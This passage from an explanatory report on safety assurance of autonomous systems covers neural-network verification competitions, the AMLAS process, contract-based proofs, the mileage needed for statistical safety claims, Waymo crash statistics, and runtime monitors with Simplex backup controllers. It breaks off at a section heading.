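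Researchers compare these tools in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the winner settled 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track, proving the property in 1,982 cases and finding a counterexample in 1,182. However, nearly a third of the questions concerned sentence classifiers with about 4,000 parameters (the numbers a network learns in training).

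The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. The 18 questions about it covered changes ranging from one pixel to all 150,528 input values. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that tools also attempted VGG-16 in 2025. A network's inclusion in the competition shows only that tools tried to answer questions about it, not that proofs routinely succeed at that size.

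Results for small images give a better idea of the difficulty. One of the 2026 entries was a network trained specifically to make such proofs easier and tested on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of images 32 pixels square. Of the test images, it labelled 83.5% correctly, and a tool could prove the label both correct and stable for 66.0% with ε at 2/255. A version trained for ε at 8/255 labelled 57.2% correctly, with proofs for 35.5%.

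Eight of the 13 tools entered in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or omitted a required counterexample, though the winner did so only once. The runner-up, Vibecheck, had no such errors, and two researchers built it in two months with an AI coding tool. Ladner and colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check, which would matter more to a certifying body than the ranking.

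### Why a stable detector can miss a pedestrian

One set of competition networks, ACAS Xu, advises an aircraft how to turn to avoid colliding with another. Each network has only 13,000 parameters and five inputs, which describe the positions and motion of the two aircraft. An engineer can therefore write a real safety requirement for the network, such as never advising "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is close ahead and approaching.

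For a camera, the corresponding requirement would be that every image containing a pedestrian gets the label "pedestrian". Nobody can write this as a formula because nobody has defined a pedestrian in terms of pixel values. Engineers instead prove robustness around particular images, which leaves several gaps.

A robust network can be consistently wrong. If it labels a woman pushing a bicycle as "other", a proof of robustness shows that it will still label her "other" when the brightness changes slightly. The proof doesn't cover a pedestrian who looks different from everyone in the images chosen for it.

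The changes are also usually tiny. One competition set models camera movement, and its examples include a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. A pedestrian taking one step changes far more of the image. Some newer methods vary the amount of fog instead of individual pixels, which is closer to what a driver would care about, but they still start from a fixed set of images.

These proofs can rule out some erratic behaviour, and for a small network like ACAS Xu they can do much more. Tests are needed to find how often a camera misses pedestrians or VEC123's sensor misses aircraft, because the proofs don't give these rates.

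### The six stages of AMLAS

Test results mean little unless the test data resemble the conditions of use and the developers haven't tuned the network to them. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a process for collecting this evidence and arranging it into an argument. The guidance comes from the University of York. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, apply its six stages to a car's detector for stop signs:

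1. Scoping. Engineers decide how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable for the whole car, perhaps by comparison with a careful driver. From this and the stopping distance, they derive requirements for the detector. It must detect a sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
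2. Requirements for the network. These use measures that developers can test. Here the network needs a "mean average precision" of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed, false and misplaced detections. It must reach this in rain, fog, glare and darkness, and with damaged or partly hidden signs.
3. Data. The images must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Photographs from Germany show some signs that British roads don't have, so engineers remove those images. If there are too few pictures of heavy rain, they add synthetic ones.
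4. Training. Developers record their design choices and test candidate networks on images kept back for this purpose. They then choose among the networks that pass, weighing missed signs against false ones.
5. Verification. Testers independent of the developers use images that the developers have never had, including deliberately hard ones such as a half-hidden sign in fog and poor light. They may add proofs of robustness.
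6. Deployment. The car's computer may store the network's parameters less precisely than the developers' machines, so engineers repeat the tests on it. They also plan how to notice conditions that the earlier stages did not allow for.

The data stage can require many images. Paterson and colleagues list four levels each of rain, fog and glare, and three each of lighting, obstruction and damage, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,728 combinations. They ask for images of every combination that can occur. Ten images of each would come to more than 17,000 for stop signs alone.

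The 95% requirement also has to hold for each sign separately, and an average score such as mean average precision cannot show that it does. A detector could find 19 of 20 stop signs in every frame where they appear and miss the twentieth, which has faded, in all of its frames. It would average 95%, but the car would drive past one stop sign in twenty. VEC123 has the same problem, because if its camera misses a grey aircraft against a grey cloud, it will probably miss it in the next frame too.

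AMLAS makes the evidence easier to inspect, but it can't make a poor detector good. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency-braking system and notes that the process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence. An assessor still has to judge whether they are convincing. Paterson and colleagues think that how to define precise measures for the requirements is an open question. They also describe a system for diagnosing prostate cancer in which a new hazard was found only during use. The system could identify a cancer correctly but mark too little of the affected tissue.

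### Combining guarantees

Engineers can combine the evidence for individual components through assume-guarantee reasoning. They write a contract for each component that states what it guarantees and what it assumes about its neighbours. In *Modular Verification of Autonomous Space Robotics* (2019), Farrell, Cardoso and colleagues write such contracts in logic and support each one with tests or proofs.

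For VEC123, the four links from detection to flight might become these contracts, whose time limits have to fit within the 30 seconds before a collision:

- Sensor: if visibility is at least 5 kilometres, it reports every intruder by the time it is 3 kilometres away.
- Executive: if it receives a report, it orders avoidance within 5 seconds.
- Planner: if it receives the order and the intruder holds its course, it issues a safe path within 2 seconds.
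- Flight controls: if they receive a safe path, they complete the turn within 15 seconds.

This combination is sound because each component's guarantee provides what the next one relies on, and the times add up to 22 seconds. The conclusion still depends on the assumptions about visibility and the intruder's course.

Now suppose the Executive waits for a path before it enters the avoid phase, while the planner waits for the avoid phase before it calculates a path:

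- Executive: □(path ⇒ ◇avoiding)
- Planner: □(avoiding ⇒ ◇path)

Using each guarantee to justify the other's assumption does not prove that the aircraft will avoid the intruder. Both formulas are also true if neither event ever happens, so VEC123 could fly into the other aircraft with both contracts satisfied.

Some circular arguments are valid. Suppose two aircraft start at different altitudes, and each is guaranteed to hold its altitude for the next second if the other has held its own so far. Both conditions are true at the start, so both aircraft hold their altitude for the first second, then for the next, and so on. The argument works because each guarantee depends only on what has already happened.

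If tests support some of the contracts, engineers can add the failure rates to get an upper limit for the whole chain. Suppose the sensor breaks its contract in at most 1% of encounters, the planner in at most 0.1% and the flight controls in at most 0.01%, and the Executive never does. Then the chain fails in at most 1.11% of encounters, even if the failures are related.

A contract can also be broader than what has been proved. A later paper by Dennis, also called *Verifying autonomous systems*, uses contracts to show that a rescue rover will plan a route to its charger when its battery runs low, if a route exists. One contract covers how the rover's agent chooses between any positions on the map, but the model checker had confirmed this only for particular positions.

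### Vehicles joining a platoon

In a platoon, vehicles follow closely behind a leader with a human driver. A car that wants to join in the middle sends the leader a request. The leader tells the vehicle behind the chosen place to drop back until the gap is about 17 metres, and then sends the car its agreement. The car's driver changes lane by hand, and the car then takes over first the speed and then the steering.

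Kamali, Dennis and colleagues (2016) needed two verification tools in *Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning*. AJPF could check the agent's actual code, but it took around 12 hours, could not express time limits and was too slow for a whole platoon. With AJPF, they proved that a car never starts to change lane unless it believes the leader has agreed, and never switches on automatic steering unless it believes it is close enough to the vehicle in front.

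Kamali and colleagues modelled the whole platoon, a leader and three followers, as timed automata, which are state machines with clocks. The model checker Uppaal took less than three seconds to verify properties of this model, including that a car receives the agreement only after the gap has opened. Another verified property was that a complete join takes 50 to 90 seconds. The model assumes that a lane change takes 15 to 25 seconds and each distance adjustment takes 5 to 15 seconds. One lane change and three adjustments would take only 30 to 70 seconds, and they don't explain the difference.

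A theorem combines the AJPF and Uppaal results. In the AJPF verification, messages and sensor reports could arrive at any time, which covers every possible timing in the platoon. The Uppaal verification used simplified agents with the same inputs and outputs as the real ones. The theorem assumes that an agent's reasoning takes no time, and it excludes properties that mix belief with deadlines, such as "the agent believes this within five seconds". Together, the results imply that no car starts to join until there is a gap for it.

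This also requires that a car believes the leader has agreed only when the leader has. The researchers didn't have the full communications software, so they used a simple model of it. They built the timed automata by hand but checked that the agent's code matched the automata's untimed behaviour. They assumed that vehicles always adjust their spacing in time and that the leader handles one request at a time. They did not verify the steering, speed control or sensors.

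The most worrying gap is that the agent has no procedure for keeping the platoon safe when messages are delayed, or for dissolving it if the delay persists. The researchers left these procedures out because adding them made the program too large for AJPF to verify any property. A certifying body would probably prefer a program that can handle lost messages to a fully verified one that cannot. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (2018) extends the approach to questions of space.

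### Four methods for a Mars rover

*Heterogeneous Verification of an Autonomous Curiosity Rover* (Cardoso, Farrell and colleagues, 2020) uses a different verification method for each part of a simulated NASA rover that runs an agent program. The rover patrols three waypoints, skips any with high radiation and should keep its arm and mast closed in strong wind.

| Part | Tool | Result |
|---|---|---|
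| Agent program | AJPF | If the agent sets off for a waypoint, it eventually believes it has arrived |
| Handling of sensor information | Dafny, a program verifier | The agent takes no action until the wheels, arm and mast are ready, and is never at waypoint B while its information shows high radiation there |
| Messages to the wheels, arm and mast | FDR4, a model checker for communicating processes | Each command reaches the right part and eventually gets a reply |
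| Assumptions about wind and radiation | Runtime monitors | The monitors check during each run that the readings fit the assumptions, which proves nothing about other runs |

The result about arriving at a waypoint presumably relies on a model in which the wheels work, because a rover stuck in sand would have no reason to believe it had arrived. Cardoso and colleagues also assumed that the battery would last.

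One of the Dafny conditions requires the program to classify the surroundings as "fine" if wind and radiation are both below 5. A program that always returned "fine" would satisfy this condition. Safety depends more on the converse, that the program classifies the surroundings as "fine" *only* if both are below 5.

Nobody proved that the simulated rover moves like the real one, that its sensors are accurate or that the underlying C++ and Python code is correct. Cardoso and colleagues considered verifying that code infeasible at the time, although AI-written proofs may since have made it more practical. They also left linking the four sets of results to future work. For example, the Dafny model has its own version of the agent's decisions, and nobody showed that these always match the decisions of the program that drives the rover.

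## How much testing a whole-system safety claim needs

Engineers can avoid linking separate proofs by running the complete system and counting its accidents. A flight of VEC123 would test the agent program, sensor, planner and flight controls together, including interactions that nobody thought to specify. But serious accidents are rare, so even a long run without one is weaker evidence of safety than it seems.

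### Three divided by n

Suppose a system has the same probability p of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find an upper bound on p, engineers look for the value at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p, the left side is very close to e^(−pn), so pn = −ln 0.05 ≈ 3, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

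After 3,000 encounters without a failure, for example, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000. This means a system with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of getting through all 3,000 without a failure. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that the system is that safe, because that probability also depends on how safe there was reason to think the system was before the test.

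*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report from the research institute RAND, applies this calculation to driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles on American roads. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

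The human rate has hardly changed. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates it at 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles for 2025 in *Trump's Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025*, so the requirement is 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which raises the requirement to 294 million miles, because it takes more driving to show that a machine matches safer human drivers.

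These figures are minimums because they assume no deaths during the test. A single death raises the bound from 3/n to about 4.7/n, which increases the required distance from 272 million miles to 431 million. Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, which Kalra and Paddock put at 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. Injury rates can be tested over far fewer miles because injuries are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a fleet could show that it matches them with about 4 million injury-free miles.

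Aviation sets stricter targets for its most critical functions, commonly no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the same bound, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 34 years with 10,000 aircraft flying continuously. Butler and Finelli of NASA concluded in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that testing alone could not establish such rates.

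Butler and Finelli also examined a possible shortcut: fixing each fault as it is found and extrapolating the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to less than 0.1% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach Butler and Finelli's target after engineers removed 23 faults, but finding the last of these would take about 340,000 years. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) likewise rejects safety claims extrapolated from how often human drivers have to take over from a driverless car.

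### What the bound assumes

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent, that they represent the conditions of use and that the system stays the same.

Miles are not fully independent. A fault that appears only when a power cut switches off the traffic lights across a city would affect the whole fleet on one evening, and the millions of miles driven before then would not have revealed it. Zhao and colleagues accept that the independence assumption may fail, but consider it a reasonable approximation in many practical cases.

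Test miles represent only the places and weather in which the fleet drove them. A car tested only in Phoenix has no record of driving in snow, and VEC123 could fly thousands of hours over open sea without meeting the traffic it would find near an airport.

An update changes the system, so strictly speaking, testing starts again from zero. If a new software release has driven 20 million miles without a death, those miles show only that its death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, roughly 14 times the human rate. Anyone who adds the previous release's miles is assuming that the update made nothing worse.

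The result also depends on what testers record as a failure. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a driverless car's planned movement or intervenes. In their made-up log of 50,000 decisions, the monitor intervenes unnecessarily twice and allows a dangerous movement twice, so it is right 99.992% of the time. But if only 20 of those decisions called for intervention, it missed one danger in ten. A log that recorded only the total of four failures would hide that rate. Salako and Muhammad found that even deliberately cautious assessments based on such coarse logs can be dangerously optimistic.

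It can also be hard to tell whether an intervention was necessary. Once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so testers have to reconstruct it, usually in simulation.

### Starting from prior confidence

Kalra and Paddock's calculation considers only the miles a car has driven. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system safety mailing list, objects that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions, and that these give some confidence in it before it reaches the road. The post's writer had worked with colleagues on conservative Bayesian inference, a method that takes this confidence into account.

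Bayesian methods start with a prior, which assigns probabilities to the possible failure rates, and update it with test results. Assessors usually have to specify the whole prior, and when accidents are very rare, arbitrary details of it can determine the result. In the conservative version, assessors state only the beliefs they can defend. They then use a theorem to find the least favourable prior that fits those beliefs, and base the assessment on it.

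Zhao and colleagues give the example of a company that wants its car to cause deaths at a hundredth of the rate of human drivers. Before road testing, an assessor is 90% confident that the car meets this goal. The testing needs to establish only that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. In the least favourable case, there is a 90% probability that the car only just meets its goal and a 10% probability that it is very slightly worse than a human driver.

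The calculation is easiest in odds. If h is the human death rate, g the goal and n the number of miles without a death, then:

odds after the test = odds before × e^((h − g)n)

Raising a prior confidence of 90% to 95% means raising the odds from 9:1 to 19:1, a factor of about 2.1. This takes 69 million miles of driving without a death. A car that meets the goal has a 99% chance of achieving that, while a car at the human rate has a 47% chance, a ratio of about 2.1.

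| Confidence before the test | Miles without a death needed for 95% confidence | Confidence after 69 million such miles |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 69 million | 95% |
| 50% | 273 million | 68% |
| 10% | 476 million | 19% |

Zhao and colleagues calculated the figures of 69 million and 476 million miles, and the other figures follow from the same formula. Someone with strong prior confidence in the system needs a test only a quarter as long as Kalra and Paddock's, while a sceptic needs one longer than theirs.

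The last column shows the danger of a mistaken prior. An assessor whose prior is 90% when the evidence justifies only 50% would stop after 69 million miles and report 95% confidence, but the right figure would be 68%. An assessor who started at 95% wouldn't need to test the car at all. A 69-million-mile test is also too short to expose a bad car reliably. A car with twice the human death rate would have a 22% chance of passing it, compared with about 0.25% for a test of 275 million miles.

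If a death occurs during the test, the same method raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion, far more than the classical calculation requires after one death. The assessor has said only that the car probably meets its goal, which leaves open that a car meeting the goal is almost perfect. If so, a death would be strong evidence that this car doesn't meet it. Even without a death, no number of miles will support a claim that the car is safer than its original goal requires.

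A proof about the agent program can raise the prior, but the prior also depends on confidence in the rest of the car. Suppose the assessor is 90% confident in the agent and 90% confident in everything else, and treats the two as independent. The prior is then 81%, and the test takes 138 million miles. A proof that raises confidence in the agent to 100% halves the test to 69 million miles. If confidence in everything else is only 60%, the same proof shortens the test by less than a tenth, from 258 million to 235 million miles.

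Even for the agent, a proof doesn't justify complete confidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest estimating the right level of confidence from how many past systems that passed similar verification turned out to be free of dangerous faults. Few autonomous systems have such a history yet, so for now the 90% would be largely a matter of judgement.

The method can also carry evidence over from one software version to the next, or from one city to another. Suppose the old version has driven its 69 million miles without a death. An assessor who is certain that the new version is no worse needs no further miles. One who is 99% sure needs about 19 million, and one who is 80% sure needs about 170 million. The last figure is higher than the original 69 million because the assessor had good reason to trust the old version's design and knows much less about the new one. The method therefore gives developers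 a strong reason to make small changes whose effects they can check. The mailing-list post concludes that strong claims remain hard to prove even with these methods.

### Waymo's record on the road

As of 2016, Google's test cars had driven about 1.3 million miles autonomously. Waymo, the company that grew out of that project, runs taxis that had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Most of those miles were in Phoenix, Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo publishes the results next to an estimate for human drivers over the same distance.

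| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% fewer |

A crash counts as an injury crash if anyone involved was hurt, whoever was at fault. Waymo must report such crashes to NHTSA, and it counts those in which another road user or object touched its vehicle, unless the vehicle was properly parked. For serious injuries, Waymo relies on police reports and marks a case "unknown" if it can't get the report in time, so the serious-injury count could rise later.

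The human figures come from police crash records and traffic estimates for the same counties. They cover passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. Waymo weights them towards the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes. It also raises the injury figure because an estimated 32% of human injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without this increase, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%.

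The size of the reduction depends a good deal on the choice of baseline. Waymo's injury rate is fairly similar in all five cities, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, but the human rate ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. The reduction is therefore 90% in San Francisco and only 65% in Los Angeles. It also varies by type of crash. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes.

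Chance is unlikely to explain the overall result for injuries. Waymo's rate corresponds to about 182 injury crashes, compared with about 1,023 expected from human drivers. With 182 events, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives the rate to within about 15%, which puts the reduction between 80% and 85%. This range doesn't account for error in the human baseline, such as unreported crashes being more or less common in these cities than nationally. The baseline also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison doesn't show that Waymo is safer than a sober, attentive driver.

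Serious crashes are much rarer. The 95% reduction means about 3 crashes where human drivers would have had 58. Allowing for chance, the true reduction could be between about 85% and 99%.

Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately because it hasn't driven enough miles to compare them with the human rate. At the national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even if Waymo had none, the 3/n bound on its rate would only just match the human one. The national rate also includes freeways and country roads, so it would be a poor baseline for city streets. Waymo has instead simulated its software in reconstructions of fatal human crashes in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results depend on how accurately Waymo simulated both the crash and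 its own car.

All of this comes from Waymo, but it publishes the underlying data, and a journal has reviewed the method. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to the first 56.7 million miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, separately studied about 50 million miles. It found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) describes Austin as an exception, although Waymo's figures for the city show 84% fewer injury crashes. Both studies found a large overall reduction, but the disagreement about Austin is a good reason to examine how each defines and counts crashes.

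For a certifying body, the main weakness is that Waymo pools the miles of all its software and hardware versions. The company argues that splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse, and that recent versions have driven most of the miles. Both points are fair, but the 82% still describes the fleet's history more directly than it describes the software now on the road. Waymo says these figures don't establish whether a new release is safe enough. The evidence also came too late to support the original decision to carry passengers, since the fleet gathered most of it in service. Kalra and Paddock had called it impossible to drive that far before release.

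Waymo's driving record covers the whole car, which a proof about an agent program cannot do. Understanding AI reviewed 45 of Waymo's most serious crashes and judged that the crash most clearly Waymo's fault happened because a wheel came off.

### Testing encounters instead of hours

Butler and Finelli were less pessimistic about systems that rarely have to act and can be tested quickly, because engineers can skip the idle time between inputs. They calculated that a system that receives one input a month would need 16 days of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. This doesn't help with a flight control system, which receives ten or more inputs per second.

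VEC123's avoidance of other aircraft is closer to the first kind. In the earlier illustration, VEC123 met an intruder on a collision course once every 1,000 flight hours, and one in ten of these encounters would end in a collision if it did nothing. To keep collisions to one in a billion flight hours, it may fail in at most 1 encounter in 100,000. Showing this with the 3/n bound takes 300,000 encounters without a failure. Gathering them in normal flight would take 300 million flight hours, but 100 computers that each simulate one encounter a minute would finish in about two days.

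Engineers can also choose which situations to test. The "avoid" command had 12 contexts, which combined the intruder's turn, the space to the right and the state of the pilot's data link. Three tests can cover every value of each factor, six can cover every pair of values, and twelve cover every combination. These coverage figures help reveal gaps, but they don't give a failure rate. If a program passes in eleven contexts and fails in the twelfth, the risk depends on how often the twelfth occurs. The figures also leave out any situation missing from the list, such as a second intruder.

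To estimate a rate, engineers have to draw encounters as often as they occur in the airspace, or correct for drawing them differently. Importance sampling does the latter. Suppose the intruder turns towards VEC123 at the last moment in 1 encounter in 1,000, and only these encounters lead to collisions. The engineers make half of their simulated encounters late turns, 500 times the real share, and then count each resulting collision as 1/500. If 10,000 simulations produce 50 collisions, the estimate is:

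50 × (1/500) ÷ 10,000 = 1 in 100,000

Ordinary sampling would need about 5 million simulations to produce 50 collisions. But if late turns occur in 1 encounter in 100, the true risk is ten times the estimate, and running more simulations would not correct the estimate. The method also assumes that engineers know which encounters are dangerous. Salako and Muhammad cite a call for firmer statistics on when to stop such testing, how much risk remains and how closely the simulation matches reality.

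Faithfulness is the hardest of these to establish. Engineers can start by comparing each part of the simulator with measurements, such as how fast the aircraft turns and how far away the sensor detects a small plane in haze. They can then replay recorded flights that weren't used to tune the simulator and compare the simulated distances with the real ones. The most demanding check is to predict the outcomes of new flights.

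VEC123 shows why these comparisons matter. The closest distance to the intruder was 1,129 feet in Webster and colleagues' simple model but 820 feet in their flight simulation. If the required separation had been 1,000 feet, the manoeuvre would have passed in the simple model but failed in the simulation. Nobody can check the 820 feet against a real flight, because VEC123 has never been built.

The 3/n bound also applies to these checks. Suppose a simulator wrongly shows a safe outcome in 1 encounter in 1,000. Even millions of simulations without a failure could not show that the aircraft fails less often than that. To rule out such an error rate with 95% confidence, engineers would need about 3,000 real encounters that all match the simulation. For a target of 1 failure in 100,000, they would need 300,000 matching encounters, as many as they would need to test the aircraft without a simulator.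 They could stage encounters with a second aircraft, but pilots would keep a safe margin, and the simulator most needs checking in near-collisions.

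## Monitoring in operation and approval after changes

Evidence gathered before release always leaves some assumptions unconfirmed. For example, VEC123's planner keeps a safe distance only if the intruder holds its course, and simulations cannot show that the next intruder will do so. A runtime monitor, a separate component that observes the system as it runs, can check such assumptions during every flight and trigger a safer response when one fails. Its records can also help a regulator decide whether an approval should remain in force.

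### Building a monitor from a formula

A temporal formula applies to a whole run, but a monitor observes only the part that has happened so far. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes monitors that output "true" if every continuation of the run would satisfy the formula, "false" if none would, and "?" otherwise. Once the output is "true" or "false", it never changes.

Take the rule that VEC123 must not taxi until it has clearance, written (¬taxi) U clearance. Its monitor is a small state machine that starts at "?" and responds to each new observation:

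- If VEC123 has clearance, the output becomes "true".
- If VEC123 is taxiing without clearance, the output becomes "false".
- If neither is the case, the output stays at "?".

Software can build such a machine from any formula in this logic. One common method rewrites the formula after each observation to state what the rest of the run must satisfy. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2026) proved in *The Infinite, in Finite Time* that this method is sound and complete for finite runs.

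Some formulas are beyond any monitor. In the table, ◇≤5 means "within five seconds".

| Formula | What a finite run can show |
|---|---|
| □¬collision | That it is false, once there is a collision, but never that it is true |
| ◇landed | That it is true, once the aircraft has landed, but never that it is false |
| □(B intruder ⇒ ◇B avoiding) | Neither |
| □(B intruder ⇒ ◇≤5 B avoiding) | That it is false, if five seconds pass without a response, but never that it is true |

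AJPF, the model checker, proved that the Executive satisfies the formula without a deadline. A monitor can never report a violation of this formula, because the Executive might still respond later, and can never confirm it, because another intruder might appear. With a deadline added, a monitor can detect violations and so check the time limit that AJPF's proof leaves out, but only for the current flight.

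A monitor for □¬collision would be accurate, but it could not prevent a collision because its output changes only after one has happened. To do that, a monitor must check a condition that fails while there is still time to act.

### Handing control to a simpler controller

In May 2016, a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses Auto GCAS as an example of an arrangement called Simplex.

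In Simplex, a complex primary controller normally has control. In the F-16, this was the pilot, but it could equally be a neural network. A monitor watches the aircraft's state, and a switch hands control to a simple backup controller when necessary. In the usual version, engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup but not the primary controller. The backup only has to maintain or restore safety, according to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), so it doesn't have to do the primary controller's job.

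The monitor must switch to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes admissible states, which break no safety rule, from recoverable states, in which the backup can still prevent any future violation. A car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour is in an admissible state but not a recoverable one. Because the monitor checks only at intervals, it must switch to the backup whenever the system could leave the recoverable states before the next check.

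Suppose a robot drives towards a wall at its top speed, v = 1 metre per second. The monitor checks the distance d every T = 0.1 seconds. The brakes take r = 0.1 seconds to respond and then slow the robot by b = 1 metre per second squared. The monitor must hand over if:

d < v(T + r) + v²/2b

The robot could travel 0.1 metres before the next check, another 0.1 before the brakes respond and 0.5 while braking, so the threshold is 0.7 metres. If the monitor triggered the brakes only when the wall was 0.5 metres away, which is the braking distance alone, the robot would hit it at about 0.45 metres per second. If the sensor can overstate the distance by 0.05 metres, the threshold rises to 0.75.

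The states from which an aircraft can recover can be too complicated to work out in advance. Auto GCAS instead keeps predicting the path the aircraft would take if it pulled up, and engages when that path, plus a margin, would meet the terrain. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that such checks can replace verification of the backup controller. If the backup fails to produce a new safe path, the system follows the last one that passed the check. In one case study, this provably prevented collisions among F-16s controlled by neural networks that sometimes gave unsafe commands.

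A large margin makes the switch safer but causes needless interventions. The designers of Auto GCAS ranked "do no harm" first among their requirements, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot warned that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off.

### Safe-ROS, a verified agent as the safeguard

In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) used a belief-desire-intention agent as the safeguard instead of the main decision-maker. Their four-wheeled robot inspects a nuclear waste store and navigates with unverified software built on the Robot Operating System (ROS), a widely used framework for connecting robot programs.

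The agent has a single plan. When it believes an obstacle is too close (within 5 centimetres), it orders a stop and adds the belief that the robot has stopped. A small program called the orchestrator normally passes the navigation software's commands to the wheels, but after a stop order it sends a speed of zero instead.

With AJPF, the researchers verified this property of the agent:

□(B tooClose ⇒ ◇B stopped)

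They also modelled the orchestrator in the program verifier Dafny and proved that the model sends only zero speeds when the agent has requested a stop, and otherwise passes commands on unchanged. The real orchestrator is a Python program, so somebody would still have to show that it matches the model.

The AJPF result establishes very little. The requirement was to stop "immediately", but the formula uses "eventually", a limitation the researchers acknowledge. The agent also adds the belief "stopped" straight after giving the order to stop, so the belief doesn't show that the wheels have stopped. The published extract from the model of the agent's surroundings generates "stopped" at random but never "too close". If the full model doesn't generate "too close" either, the formula holds trivially. An assessor could check this in the researchers' public code.

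With the braking figures from the earlier example, 5 centimetres is enough only if the robot goes no faster than about 0.17 metres per second. In the laboratory, the researchers moved cones and barrels into the robot's way, and it stopped every time. In simulation, the agent had to intervene often, even after the researchers adjusted the navigation software to stay further from obstacles.

Benjumea and colleagues write that more research is needed to establish overall system safety. Their proofs don't cover perception errors, delayed messages or faulty wheels. They also note that a simple hardware cut-off could do the agent's current job. An agent would be more useful for the harder tasks they plan, such as guiding the robot back to a door.

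### Errors that the monitor shares

The Safe-ROS agent and the navigation software use the same laser scanner and the same computer, although the researchers want to separate the two systems eventually. If the scanner misses a thin pole, the navigation software may steer the robot into it, and the agent will not stop the robot.

Suppose a system's sensor misses 1 obstacle in 100. If the monitor has its own equally good sensor and the errors are independent, both miss only 1 obstacle in 10,000. If the monitor shares the system's sensor, both miss 1 in 100. Separate sensors can also fail together. If a tenth of the misses happen in fog that blinds both sensors, both will miss at least 1 obstacle in 1,000.

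Simplex mainly protects against bad decisions made from accurate data. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a design for unmanned aircraft that sends the same sensor data to both controllers, so faulty data would reach both. The guarantee also requires the backup and the switch to execute correctly, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out, so if they share a computer with the main controller, a crash could disable all three at once.

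Engineers can add checks for missing signals and implausible values. Auto GCAS needs them because a faulty navigation unit could make it roll upside down and pull towards the ground. It therefore doesn't intervene if a system it relies on has failed.

These checks can't detect a sensor that reports an empty sky when there is an intruder, because its readings look normal. Bollig gives a small example of a system whose faulty and fault-free runs look identical to the observer, so no monitor can tell them apart. In another example, every fault eventually produces a visible signal, but the delay can be arbitrarily long. For VEC123, the remedy would be a second sensor of a different kind, such as a receiver for other aircraft's radio signals alongside a camera. The two sensors together would still miss an aircraft that transmits nothing and that the camera fails to detect.

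### When there is no safe state

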